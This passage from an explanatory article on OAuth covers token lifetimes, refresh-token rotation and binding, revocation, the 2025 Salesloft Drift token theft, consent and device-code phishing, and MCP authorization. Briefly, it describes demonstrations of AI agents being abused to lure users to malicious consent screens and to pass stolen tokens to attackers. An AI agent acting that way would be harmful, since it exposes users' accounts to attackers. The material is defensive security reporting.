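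This can surprise even developers. In the forum thread *Multiple OAuth clients in the same Google Cloud project*, a developer describes a product with two clients, one for a Gmail add-on and one for the company's server. When a user logged out of the add-on, the product revoked the server's token, and the add-on lost its access as well. The only fix the developer found was to split the product into two Google projects.

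An application can request permissions in stages without merging them into one authorization. Denniss describes keeping one authorization for contacts and another for the calendar, which he considers more burdensome for developers than merging. But if the server keeps the two grants separate, someone who steals the calendar token can access only the calendar, and the application can give up one grant without losing the other. Merging saves developers from managing separate grants, but it creates a single credential that gives access to everything the user has ever approved for the application.

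## How long does a grant last, and what ends it?

A grant lasts until it reaches a time limit or someone revokes it. Some of the largest services set no fixed limit for most applications that stay active. Access tokens may expire after an hour, but how long access lasts depends on the rules for refresh tokens, which differ widely between services.

### One-hour tokens, years of access

Suppose an AI agent reads a user's calendar at eight every morning. Its access tokens last an hour, and its refresh token expires after 90 days without use. Each morning the agent exchanges the refresh token for a new access token, which restarts the 90-day period, so the refresh token won't expire from disuse while the agent keeps to this schedule. The agent holds a valid access token for one hour a day, about 4% of the time, but it could get one at any other hour too.

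An idle limit like this ends access only if the gap between two refreshes is longer than the limit. Under a 90-day limit, five evenly spaced refreshes a year keep access alive indefinitely. A developer can schedule these refreshes regardless of what the user is doing, and so can a thief with a working copy of the token.

A fixed limit starts when the user approves the application, and refreshing tokens doesn't extend it. Under a six-month limit, the calendar agent would lose access twice a year, no matter how often it ran.

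OAuth 2.0 requires neither kind of limit. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft for the OAuth working group, points out that the standard only describes refresh tokens as "typically long-lasting". The IETF's 2025 security guidance recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of disuse, which may be the same for everybody or vary with the client or the sensitivity of the grant.

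Watson's draft would let the server report both limits to the client in two new fields of the token response. In the draft's example, a service has a seven-day idle limit and a user has granted access for ten days. The first response gives those two figures. If the client refreshes on day 2, it must refresh again within seven days and has eight days of authorization left. If it refreshes on day 7, both figures are three days, because the refresh token may not outlast the user's authorization. A client that waits until day 8 for its first refresh gets an error, although the authorization has two days left.

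### Limits at different services

Google and Microsoft rely mostly on idle limits. Spotify switched to a fixed limit in 2026, as it announced in *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026). Most of the table's figures come from the companies' own documentation. Google's six months and the figures for QuickBooks, an accounting service, come from *What invalid_grant actually means, provider by provider* (2026), a guide by WorkOS, which sells login software.

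| Service | Idle limit | Fixed limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 6 months | None for most applications; 7 days for most applications still in testing |
| Microsoft, most applications | 90 days | None, unless an administrator requires regular logins |
| Microsoft, applications that run inside a web page | — | 24 hours |
| Spotify | — | 6 months |
| QuickBooks | 100 days | 5 years |

Microsoft's 90 days is not a maximum for most applications, because each refresh returns a new refresh token with its own 90 days. The calendar agent could therefore run for years. For applications inside a web page, the new token keeps the original token's expiry time, so 24 hours is the maximum.

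Google has several other rules that can end access. An account can have at most 100 live refresh tokens per client, and creating another cancels the oldest without warning. A company's administrators can limit sessions on Google's cloud platform to between one and 24 hours. Google also deletes clients that have been inactive for six months, which removes the risk that someone will steal and use an abandoned application's credentials.

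GitHub makes token expiry optional for one common kind of application. According to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*, developers can choose access tokens that last eight hours, with refresh tokens that last six months. But developers have to write extra code to handle expiry, and they gain little from it directly.

Spotify applied its six-month limit to new applications on 18 June 2026 and to existing ones from 20 July. It wanted users to confirm regularly that an application should still have access. After six months, the user has to sign in again, but the scopes they approved earlier carry over if the application asks for the same ones. The limit should therefore end access for applications that people have forgotten, but it does less to make them reconsider what the applications they still use are allowed to do.

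### Spotting a stolen refresh token

Time limits do little against a thief who uses a stolen token the same day. Services have two main ways to protect refresh tokens from theft, and the IETF's guidance requires one or the other for public clients, such as phone and desktop applications.

With refresh-token rotation, each refresh token works once. Suppose that a thief copies the calendar agent's current token:

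1. The thief exchanges the copy for an access token and a new refresh token. The server marks the old refresh token as used.
2. The next morning the agent presents the old token, since it doesn't know about the exchange.
3. The server sees the same token for a second time and concludes that two parties have it. It can't tell which one is the thief, so it cancels the newest refresh token as well.
4. Both lose the ability to refresh, and the user has to authorize the agent again.

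If the agent refreshes first, the thief's attempt triggers the same alarm. Either way, the server detects the theft only when the second party tries to refresh. An agent that runs daily would expose the theft within a day. If the user stopped opening the application a year ago, the application may never send its copy of the token to the server again, and the thief can keep refreshing.

Microsoft issues a new refresh token at each use but doesn't revoke the old one, which it tells developers to delete securely. Replacement alone can't reveal a theft, since both tokens continue to work.

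Rotation can also lead a server to treat an ordinary fault as theft. If the connection fails just after the server issues a new token, the client never receives it and tries the old one again. Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, responds to a reused token by cancelling the current refresh token and its access tokens. The accounting service Xero lets the client retry with the old token for 30 minutes, although a thief with a copy could do the same. WorkOS also warns that if two processes refresh a QuickBooks connection at once, the second gets an error, and QuickBooks may treat the collision as an attack and revoke the tokens it has just given the first. An agent that divides a job among several processes needs to let only one of them refresh at a time.

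The other protection ties the token to a cryptographic key that the client holds. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, sets out a standard way to do this. The client creates a public and private key pair and signs a short message with the private key when it requests a token. The server binds the token to the public key, and the client must then send a freshly signed message each time it uses the token.

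Google supports DPoP for refresh tokens and strongly recommends it for public clients and applications that handle very sensitive data. DPoP binds a token to a key, so a thief who steals the token without the key can't use it even once, whereas rotation can only reveal that a stolen token has been used.

### Cutting access off early

Google tells developers to revoke an application's tokens as soon as they no longer need them. An agent could revoke its access after finishing a one-off task, though the user has to rely on the developer to build this in.

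Revoking a refresh token prevents the client from using it to get new access tokens, but an access token already issued may work until it expires, because many resource servers don't check back with the authorization server. For this reason, Britain's Ministry of Justice refuses in its *Token Lifetime Policy* to extend its access tokens beyond one hour. If someone stole an eight-hour token, the ministry could not end the session until the token expired.

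Under Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation, the login service notifies participating services, such as mail, of events that should end access, so they can reject a token before it expires. *Defending and Threat Hunting OAuth Consent Phishing* (2026), a guide by the security consultancy Security Risk Advisors, puts the delay in ending access at minutes instead of roughly an hour. Because Microsoft can cancel these tokens early, it also lets them last longer. Entra Diff's *What changed on this day* (2025), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, lists a lifetime of 20 to 28 hours. A token that lasts a day can therefore be safer than an ordinary one-hour token, provided somebody notices the problem.

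Google notifies developers who join its Cross-Account Protection service when it revokes a token, so that their applications can stop work and delete the user's data. But a malicious developer can ignore the notice and keep any data already copied.

### What a password change does

People who suspect that someone has got into their account often change the password. This may do nothing about an application they have authorized, because the application never had the password. The FBI warned in IC3's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) that a password change doesn't end such access. That is good general advice, but it isn't true of every service:

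| Service and type of token | After the user changes the password |
| --- | --- |
| Google, with at least one mail scope | Access ends, with exceptions |
| Google, without a mail scope | Access continues |
| Microsoft, public client, user logged in with a password | Access ends |
| Microsoft, public client, user logged in without a password | Access continues |
| Microsoft, confidential client | Access continues |
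| Atlassian | Access ends |

Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that the rule for mail covers both access and refresh tokens. The rule exempts programs built with Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own products, even when they read mail. The token that an Android phone uses to sync the account also stays valid if the user changes the password on that phone. Mail programs already connected through the older IMAP protocol can stay connected until the access token expires, usually within an hour.

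Winser and Chun (2016), in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, explained that Google had announced a similar rule for a broader set of scopes in late 2015, then dropped it for business customers and settled on mail alone to limit confusion and disruption. The rule still affects other scopes when an application has merged its permissions. If the scheduling application from the previous section has one token for both calendar and mail, a password change ends its access to both, but a token for the calendar alone keeps working.

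At Microsoft, an administrator who resets a user's password in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center also revokes the tokens of confidential clients, but one who resets it in the Azure portal does not. A malicious application can run on a server as a confidential client, and it would then keep its access after the user changes their own password. Users and administrators can also revoke all of a user's refresh tokens, which works for every type of client.

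The entry for Atlassian, which makes project management software, comes from a developer who quoted its documentation in the forum thread *OAuth rotating tokens*. Because the rules differ so much between services, removing the application itself is the only safe response for someone who doesn't know them. This is necessary even after changing a Google password, because an application without a mail scope would otherwise keep its access.

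### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens to take data from many companies without deceiving anyone there. They stole the tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, had bought Drift the year before. The Record reported that businesses typically connected Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, to keep track of these conversations. Drift therefore held tokens for the customer records of many companies.

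The intrusion had started months earlier. Salesloft hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate and published the findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. From March to June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

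*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves then exported large volumes of data from Salesforce, including user details, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google's analysts concluded that the thieves were mainly after credentials, because they searched the exported data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers sometimes include such secrets in support requests, so read access to support cases could lead to access to other systems. The thieves deleted the records of their export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived.

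On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. At first Salesloft believed the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

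Salesforce then disabled all its connections to Salesloft's products. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. Salesforce restored the connections on 7 September, except for Drift, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. Salesloft brought Drift back on 16 September with new credentials.

The number of victims is less certain than the dates. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Austin Larsen of Google as referring to more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The higher figure is probably closer to the number of organizations exposed, since companies had reasons not to come forward, but the thieves may not have taken data from all of them. Security Risk Advisors lists the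 security vendors Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler among those affected.

An idle limit would have protected only companies that had stopped using Drift but left it connected. A six-month fixed limit would have left every connection approved since February open to theft. Key binding might have stopped the thieves, but only if Drift had kept its keys out of their reach. Mandiant found that the thieves had also taken secrets from Drift's or Salesloft's systems.

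Salesforce customers could have used a simpler check, accepting Drift's tokens only from the known set of internet addresses that Drift used. This could have blocked the thieves' requests that came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Clari/Salesloft now recommends such restrictions for its Clari product.

OAuth did make it easier to stop the theft, because Salesloft could invalidate its customers' OAuth tokens centrally and customers only had to reconnect. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed codes that a program presents like a password. Salesloft could not cancel these keys, so each customer had to revoke them at the other service.

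A similar incident followed in November 2025, when Salesforce detected unusual activity through applications made by Gainsight, whose software helps companies retain customers. Salesforce again revoked the access and refresh tokens for these applications and removed them from its marketplace.

### The cost of expiry

Shorter limits would reduce the number of valid tokens that could be stolen, but they would also interrupt legitimate applications. Watson expects the disruption to be worst for programs that work in the background, such as travel planners that monitor a user's inbox. When one of these loses access, the user may not notice until it has missed something.

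Frequent expiry also means frequent prompts. In the forum thread *24h refresh token lifetime for single page applications*, a developer of a Microsoft Teams application called daily login requests "a very negative experience for most users". Microsoft says that users usually don't have to enter anything and see only a page reload, but even this requires an open browser, which an agent working overnight doesn't have.

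If an agent is connected to ten services and each has a fixed six-month limit, the user has to renew access 20 times a year. With a 24-hour limit, that rises to 3,650. A user who sees ten consent screens a day would probably stop reading them, so very short limits could make users more likely to approve a malicious request.

Much of the disruption comes from access expiring without warning, which Watson's two fields are meant to prevent. A client that has the expiry date can prompt users to renew access while they are already using the application. Watson also suggests that services let users extend a grant from a settings page, without going through the application.

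Time limits can also vary with the sensitivity of the data. A client could hold a short-lived token for financial records and a long-lived one for a person's name and email address. Watson acknowledges that separate tokens mean more work for developers and more prompts for users.

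## How does consent phishing work, and what reduces it?

In consent phishing, the victim approves the attacker's application through a genuine login page and consent screen. The provider, such as Microsoft or Google, then issues genuine tokens. Ordinary phishing instead relies on a fake login page, which a careful person may recognize by its address.

### Genuine pages, dishonest application

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) described how consent phishing works in a notice dated 1 September 2026. The attacker registers an application under a legitimate-sounding name, such as that of a storage or identity verification service, and chooses the permissions it will request, which may include reading and writing the victim's files and mail. The attacker sends the victim a link by email or text message. The victim logs in on the provider's own page, so the password never reaches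 the attacker. If the victim then clicks "Allow", the attacker's application gets access.

The attack passes every check in the authorization-code flow. The redirect URI matches the registered one because the attacker registered it. As the first section explained, neither PKCE nor a second factor checks whether the application is malicious.

The user has to make that judgement from a screen that the attacker partly wrote. *Would You Click ‘Accept’?*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that an attacker can call an application "Adobe", add a familiar logo and give a homepage address that looks right. The provider displays these details on its own page, so a user may assume that the provider has checked them. Looking at the address bar gives false reassurance, since the address is correct. Users face the same doubt about who is behind a name in MCP, where clients can register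 automatically.

The list of permissions is a better clue, but still a weak one. Many legitimate applications request permission to read mail, and the excessive requests described earlier make a broad one look normal.

### The Google Docs worm, May 2017

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails that looked like invitations to a Google Doc, many of them from people they knew. The link led to a genuine Google page, where an application named "Google Docs" requested access to the user's account. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, the application requested permission to "read, send, delete, and manage" email, along with access to contacts. The real Google Docs is already part of a Google account and does not need to request this access.

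Once a user approved the request, the application sent the same message to that user's contacts. This made it a worm, a program that uses each victim to reach more victims. If each victim has 200 contacts and 1% of them approve the request, each victim leads to two more. One initial victim would then lead to 1,024 new victims in the tenth round and about a million in the twentieth.

According to Google's *Protecting you against phishing*, Google stopped the campaign within an hour of detecting it, and fewer than 0.1% of users were affected. Gizmodo traced the widely repeated figure of one million victims to this percentage of Gmail's more than one billion users, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a count. Gizmodo also cited Reddit posts by members of Google's security team, who wrote that the application was removed within 30 minutes of the first report. Cisco Talos received reports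 of the emails over roughly two hours, which suggests that the worm was spreading before Google noticed it, or that messages kept arriving after Google disabled it.

Google said in a follow-up statement that the campaign had used people's contact information but that its investigation had found no other data exposed (quoted in Roberts, 2017, *Everyone's Getting Blasted With This Google Docs Scam*). The application had permission to read and delete all of their mail, so the damage could have been much worse. The article recommended two-factor authentication, which helps protect against stolen passwords but would not have stopped this worm.

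Google removed the malicious applications, revoked their access centrally, and told users they did not need to do anything more. Salesloft later revoked Drift's tokens centrally too.

IBTimes UK's *Google was warned of Google Docs phishing technique 6 years ago* reported that an American security researcher said he had described the technique to Google in 2012 and received a "modest bounty".

Google then tightened its rules on application names. In *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users*, posted on 11 May, Agarwal (2017) told developers that an application's name should be unique and should not copy others. On the same day, Google (2017) announced that it was updating its registration process to detect misleading names and that some web applications would need a manual review. Google hoped to finish each review in three to seven business days,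 and until then users would see an error message instead of the consent screen.

In July, Google (2017) replaced that error message with a warning that the application was unverified. Users could get past the warning by clicking three times and typing "continue", according to The Register's *Google G-Suite spotted erecting stiff member vetting tool* (2017). This loosened the May rule, because users could again approve an application that nobody had reviewed. Google made the change partly so that developers could test their work without verifying it first. It also planned to extend verification to existing applications, and had recently let administrators of business accounts choose which applications could access their users' data.

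Google now limits unreviewed applications to 100 new users. This is probably a stronger defence against worms than the warning, since it stops each application after 100 victims, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants one particular person's mailbox.

### Smaller campaigns with better disguises

Cisco Talos predicted in 2017 that "subtle, low volume attacks" would follow the worm. The campaign in the FBI's notice fits that description. Since late 2025, attackers have messaged the personal accounts of prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. They have posed on a messaging app as government officials, journalists and other public figures, and invited targets to open a file through what appeared to be a file-sharing service. In earlier campaigns, they posed as event organizers who needed to verify a guest's identity.

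These pretexts give the victim a reason to expect a consent screen. Someone who has agreed to comment on a journalist's draft won't be surprised by a permission request from a file service. The Android studies found that people are much more likely to accept a request they expect. Attackers can create that expectation as easily as honest developers can.

Once the victim approves, the attacker can read and send mail as that person until the victim removes the application. The notice includes no estimate of how many people the attackers have reached.

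In early 2026, Wiz published an investigation that began when it found an application whose name started with a zero in place of the letter O. Wiz found three campaigns that affected more than 20 companies. In a campaign from early 2025, it identified 19 malicious applications that imitated brands such as Adobe, DocuSign and OneDrive. Several shared redirect URIs and had blank or placeholder homepages, which suggested that the same people were behind them.

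Wiz then applied its method to older records and found seven more applications from 2019 that more than 50 organizations had used. These imitated Microsoft services by replacing Latin letters with lookalike Cyrillic ones. By 2025, attackers had mostly turned to imitating other companies' products. An employee has little reason to expect a permission request from Microsoft's file service, but a DocuSign request to open a document is ordinary.

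Wiz emphasizes that the 2025 applications gave attackers lasting access to mail and files. The security company Proofpoint tracked the same campaign, but its *Microsoft OAuth App Impersonation Campaign Leads to MFA Phishing* describes the applications mainly as a way to send people to a fake login page, where the attackers stole their credentials. According to SC Media, more than two dozen users in 20 organizations approved the applications, but Proofpoint saw only five account takeovers. That number may be low partly because it wouldn't include attackers who read mail through an approved application without taking over the account.

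In a later campaign that imitated Adobe, even people who cancelled the request ended up on a phishing page, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The same article counts attempted takeovers of nearly 3,000 accounts in more than 900 organizations, but this figure covers attacks with the phishing kit Tycoon in general, only some of which involved a fake application.

AI agents give attackers a new way to carry out consent phishing. Datadog's *CoPhish* (2025) showed that an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and hosted on a genuine Microsoft domain, could lead visitors to a malicious application's consent screen and then pass the resulting token to the attacker. Datadog presented this as a demonstration and did not report any victims.

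Users can also approve agents. Microsoft now gives agents their own identities in Entra, its system for managing business customers' logins and permissions. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) warns that these identities closely follow the model for ordinary applications and can be abused in many of the same ways. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) reports that in Proofpoint's demonstration, an attacker could use consent to an agent to create new identities in the victim's organization.

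### Attacks that need no malicious application

News reports often group consent phishing with two other attacks that also give an attacker valid tokens. In those two attacks, the attacker can use a genuine program that the provider already trusts, so blocking unknown applications doesn't help.

Device-code phishing abuses a login method meant for televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard. Normally, the television displays a short code, which its owner enters on the provider's website using a phone. Once the owner has logged in, the provider sends tokens to the television. In device-code phishing, an attacker starts this process and persuades the victim to enter the code. The victim logs in on the real website, and the provider sends the tokens to the attacker.

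Both criminals and state-aligned groups have used this method against Microsoft 365 accounts, according to ITPro's *Warning issued as surge in OAuth device code phishing leads to M365*. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes Kali365, a subscription service for such attacks that was first seen in April 2026 and is advertised mainly on Telegram. Lifeboat Foundation's *FBI warns of Kali365 phishing service targeting Microsoft 365 accounts* identifies the service's method as device-code phishing.

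The other attack targets the authorization code that the provider sends back through the browser. The attacker gets the victim to log in to a genuine Microsoft application and hand over the code, then exchanges it for tokens. NVISO's *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)* (2026) describes a recent version. PKCE normally makes a stolen code useless, but it can't help if the attacker started the request, because the attacker then has the code verifier too. DeJesus's *Microsoft Entra ID OAuth Phishing and Detections* describes an earlier campaign against non-governmental organizations that also relied on Microsoft's own applications and that the security company Volexity attributed to Russian attackers.

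| Attack | What the victim does | Do limits on user consent help? | More direct defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent phishing | Approves the attacker's application | Yes, for the permissions they cover | Reviewing applications before users can approve them |
| Device-code phishing | Enters the attacker's code on the real login page | Not if the attacker uses a trusted program | Turning off device-code login for people who don't need it |
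| Authorization-code theft | Logs in to a genuine program and hands over the code | Not if the program needs no consent | Letting only the staff who need such a program use it |
| Fake application that leads to a fake login page | Enters a password and second factor on the fake page | Only partly, since cancelling may lead there too | Passkeys, which don't work on the wrong website |

Passkeys help only in the last case. In the other three, the victim logs in on the provider's real website, where a passkey works normally. The 2025 campaign led victims to a fake login page, so Proofpoint's recommendation to use phishing-resistant login was sensible.

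Recovery differs too. After consent phishing, the user can find the malicious application in the account settings and remove it. If the attacker used one of Microsoft's own programs, the settings may show no suspicious entry, and someone has to revoke the account's tokens.

### Limiting what users can approve

For years, Microsoft's business customers had permissive default settings. Microsoft's *Implement and configure consent settings* explains that any user could give an application access to their own mailbox, but not unrestricted access to all the organization's files. An attacker could therefore read an employee's mail by deceiving only that employee.

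One remedy is a setting Microsoft introduced in 2020 that prevents users from approving outside applications whose publishers Microsoft has not verified. It would have blocked at least one of the applications that Wiz examined, a fake DocuSign integration that, unlike the genuine one, came from an unverified publisher.

Verification shows which organization is behind an application, but not what it will do with the data. The named organization may not know about the application. Wiz suspects that some of the attackers had hijacked legitimate websites. The rule also blocks honest small developers who haven't been verified, so it creates some of the same difficulties as Google's reviews.

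Since 2025, Microsoft has concentrated on the permissions themselves. Its default policy now reserves a growing list of them for administrators:

| Period | Access that users can no longer approve by default |
| --- | --- |
| July–August 2025 | Files and sites in OneDrive and SharePoint |
| October–November 2025 | Mail, calendars, and Teams chats and meetings |
| June–July 2026 | Further access to contacts and tasks, and the list of people relevant to the user |

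After the change Microsoft (2025) announced in June 2025, users could still let an application read, change and send their mail, as Datadog pointed out. The autumn change closed most of that gap by blocking 20 more permissions, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. Microsoft (2026) then blocked another eight.

Changing the default matters because many organizations never change it themselves. But the policy has several gaps:

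- It leaves existing grants alone. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) assured customers that users could continue with applications they had already approved. An attacker who obtained access to a mailbox in September 2025 would therefore have kept it after the new rule took effect.
- It doesn't apply to organizations that have written their own consent policy, which may be stricter or looser.
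- It exempts some popular mail programs, so that people can still connect them without help.
- Datadog found that it did not cover notes in OneNote for applications registered inside the organization. By default, any employee can register one, and so can an attacker who has already taken over an employee's account.

Rules based on permissions also miss applications that request almost no access. Cyera's *The Long-Lived Risk of Malicious OAuth Applications* describes fake applications that requested only the user's identity. Attackers could use them to confirm that an account was real, learn about the victim's organization and then send the victim to a fake login page.

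There is little evidence of how well the new defaults work. Datadog judged that consent attacks on Microsoft's business accounts had become more difficult, and the rules almost certainly stop some of them, since an ordinary employee can no longer give a new outside application permission to read mail. But Microsoft's notices contain no estimate of how many attacks the changes would prevent. The campaign with 19 applications took place before the first change, so it doesn't show whether the changes work. The FBI has since reported attacks on personal accounts, which these policies don't cover. That may mean attackers have moved to easier targets, although prominent people's private mail would be attractive in any case.

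### Leaving the decision to administrators

Suppose an employee wants to connect the scheduling application to a company calendar. Under Microsoft's default policy before late 2025, this took one click. Now the employee has to send a request, and an administrator decides whether to trust the developer with the calendar. The administrator can make checks that few employees would make themselves, such as looking up the publisher, confirming that the redirect URI belongs to the company named on the screen, and asking why the application needs each permission.

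The employee has to wait for approval, and may not be able to request it at all. Microsoft warned its customers that users would have no way to ask unless the organization had set up a process for it. Without one, some employees will probably give up on the application, while others may forward their work to a personal account, where there is no review.

Administrators can make mistakes too, and theirs are more serious. Datadog found that people with certain administrator roles are exempt from the user consent policy, so they can approve any permission an application requests to act on their behalf. In its demonstration, an administrator could approve every category of permission for a malicious outside application without seeing an additional warning. Since one approval can cover all employees, a single mistake may expose the whole organization.

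Wiz blames part of the problem on "consent fatigue", in which people click "Accept" before they have taken in what is on the screen. Administrators with a long queue of requests and colleagues waiting for an answer are under similar pressure. Even a legitimate application may present a long list of permissions, because Microsoft advises registering them in advance. It isn't clear how often administrators approve malicious applications, but moving the decision to them will help only if they have time to investigate.

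A company can reduce the queue of requests awaiting administrator approval by approving well-known applications in advance and letting users accept low-risk permissions themselves. Microsoft also lets organizations turn off user consent entirely. Turning it off closes the gaps for low-permission applications, but administrators must then handle every harmless request too, which is likely to make approvals more routine and less careful.

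### Finding malicious applications already in place

New rules usually leave existing grants in place, so organizations also have to look for malicious applications that employees have already approved. The best figures come from *Never Just One Termite*, a report by Huntress, which sells security monitoring. In 2024, its researchers collected lists of applications from more than 8,000 organizations that use Microsoft 365, then searched them for two kinds of suspicious software.

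One kind was a set of five legitimate applications that attackers often install after breaking into an account. About 10% of the organizations had at least one. Huntress had previously investigated about 1,500 appearances of these applications and reported a false-positive rate of 1.8%, so intruders probably installed most of them. An intruder who has already stolen a login can approve an application without deceiving anyone, so these installations were not necessarily cases of consent phishing.

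The other kind was applications that attackers had built themselves, which is closer to consent phishing. Attackers invent new names for these, so searching by name was not much help. Huntress looked instead for applications that appeared in fewer than 1% of organizations and had access to only one user's data, and it had more success when it also considered how powerful their permissions were. In a wider search of all its customers, it found more than 500 malicious applications, some of which had been there for years.

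Rarity alone would produce many false alarms, because a tool a company wrote for its own staff is also rare. Wiz therefore scores each application by combining several weak signs, such as an unfamiliar redirect URI or a name that resembles a well-known product. It also uses an AI model for checks that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a web address fits the company the application claims to come from.

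Both companies sell this kind of detection, so they have an interest in finding a large problem. Huntress's warning that there is "a good chance" any given organization has a malicious application seems too strong for a rate of about one in ten. But some applications went unnoticed for years, which is good evidence that many organizations were not checking.

Wiz advises companies to review their grants regularly, especially those for applications that only one or two people have approved, and to set an alert for any application that appears for the first time. An alert can shorten an attack from years to hours, but it comes after the approval, and an attacker may need only minutes to copy a mailbox. Miller (2026), in *Defender Helps Discover and Remediate OAuth Attacks*, notes the same limit in Microsoft's monitoring product, which can help identify harmful applications but can't prevent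 them outright.

People with personal accounts have no administrator to do this for them, and most Google users in the 2021 survey rarely or never looked at their list of connected applications. The FBI advises them to confirm a sender's identity through another channel and to authorize only applications they trust. Contacting the supposed journalist through their newspaper would expose many of the impersonations in the FBI's notice. Such a check would have been less natural in 2017, when the invitation came from a friend and appeared to be for a Google product.

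## How does the Model Context Protocol use OAuth?

MCP uses OAuth to let an AI application call tools on a remote server with a particular user's permission. An MCP server offers tools that, for example, read a file or update a customer record. An MCP client, the part of the AI application that connects to servers, calls the tools the AI model selects. In OAuth terms, the MCP server is the resource server, and it accepts tokens issued by an authorization server.

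David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and released the protocol in November 2024. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, but MCP's maintainers still decide on technical changes. People from Amazon, Anthropic and Okta, which sells login software, lead the group that collects authorization problems, according to the group's Model Context Protocol charter. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

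### From no rules to OAuth

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no authorization rules. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the protocol's designers had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, connecting to a server program on the same computer. The user had installed both, so neither had to check who was making a request.

A server on the internet does need that proof, because it may hold many people's data. The version history kept by Speakeasy, a maker of developer tools, first lists authorization under March 2025, when MCP adopted the OAuth 2.1 draft. The main example in that month's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) assumed that the MCP server was also the authorization server, although the two could be separate. A company that followed the example would have had to build login and token handling into its MCP server, even if it already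 ran a login system.

The June 2025 version separated the two roles. MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, according to Aaron Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist at Okta. Each server instead publishes a document that names its authorization server, which can be the one the company already uses. Clients also had to state which server they wanted a token for, a requirement intended to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

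In November 2025, MCP added step-up authorization and a new way for clients to identify themselves when a client and server have no prior relationship. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommended that servers tell a client which scopes it needs, so that the client would not request too many.

The version of 28 July 2026 mostly fixed details that had caused trouble in use. According to the release announcement, developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. One fix addresses an attack on clients that use many authorization servers, in which a malicious server tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the code verifier along with the code. If the name of the issuing server comes with the code, clients must now check that name before redeeming the code. Authorization servers should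 send their name but don't yet have to, so the check doesn't protect users of honest servers that omit it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July changes as refinements of ideas that OAuth developers had known for years.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a public MCP server that requires no token still complies with the specification. Servers that run on the user's own computer usually exchange text with the client through a channel called stdio. Under the specification, servers using stdio should take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts, instead of following the OAuth rules. The credential is often an API key that the user has pasted into a configuration file. Such a server has no consent screen or step-up authorization, and it gets whatever access the service attached to the key.

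### Clients and servers that have never met

Registering an application in advance with each service it connects to works when there are only a few. MCP lets a user connect any client to any server, including one that went online yesterday. If 10,000 servers each had their own authorization server, registering 50 clients with all of them in advance would take 500,000 registrations.

In *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, Carleton and Parecki (2025) write that an MCP client's developer and a server's operator have typically never heard of each other's software. The same situation arises outside MCP. Slides presented at the IETF mention applications that connect to people's self-hosted Mastodon or WordPress sites, where there is no central place to register.

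MCP supports three ways for a client to get an identifier.

Pre-registration is OAuth's traditional way of registering clients. The developer can register the client and build the identifier into it, or users can register it and enter the details. Carleton and Parecki consider this the best method when the client and server already have a relationship. Otherwise it is impractical, because developers can't register with servers that don't exist yet, and few users want to manage credentials by hand.

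With dynamic client registration, the client sends its name and redirect URIs to the authorization server and immediately gets an identifier back, without needing anyone's approval. This made MCP's early growth possible, but the authorization server has to store a record for every client that registers and decide when to delete it. If 1,000 people install the same application and each copy registers separately, the server may hold 1,000 records for one product. The server also has to accept whatever name the client provides.

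With Client ID Metadata Documents, the developer instead publishes a short document at a secure web address, which becomes the client's identifier everywhere. When a client presents the address, the authorization server fetches the document, which contains at least the identifier, the client's name and its redirect URIs. The server must check that the identifier in the document matches the address exactly and that the redirect URI in the request is listed. It can keep a copy of the document, and Carleton and Parecki recommend doing so for at most 24 hours.

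| Method | Work before the first connection | What the identifier proves | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-registration | The developer or user registers with each authorization server | Whatever the operator checked | Impractical for servers the developer doesn't know |
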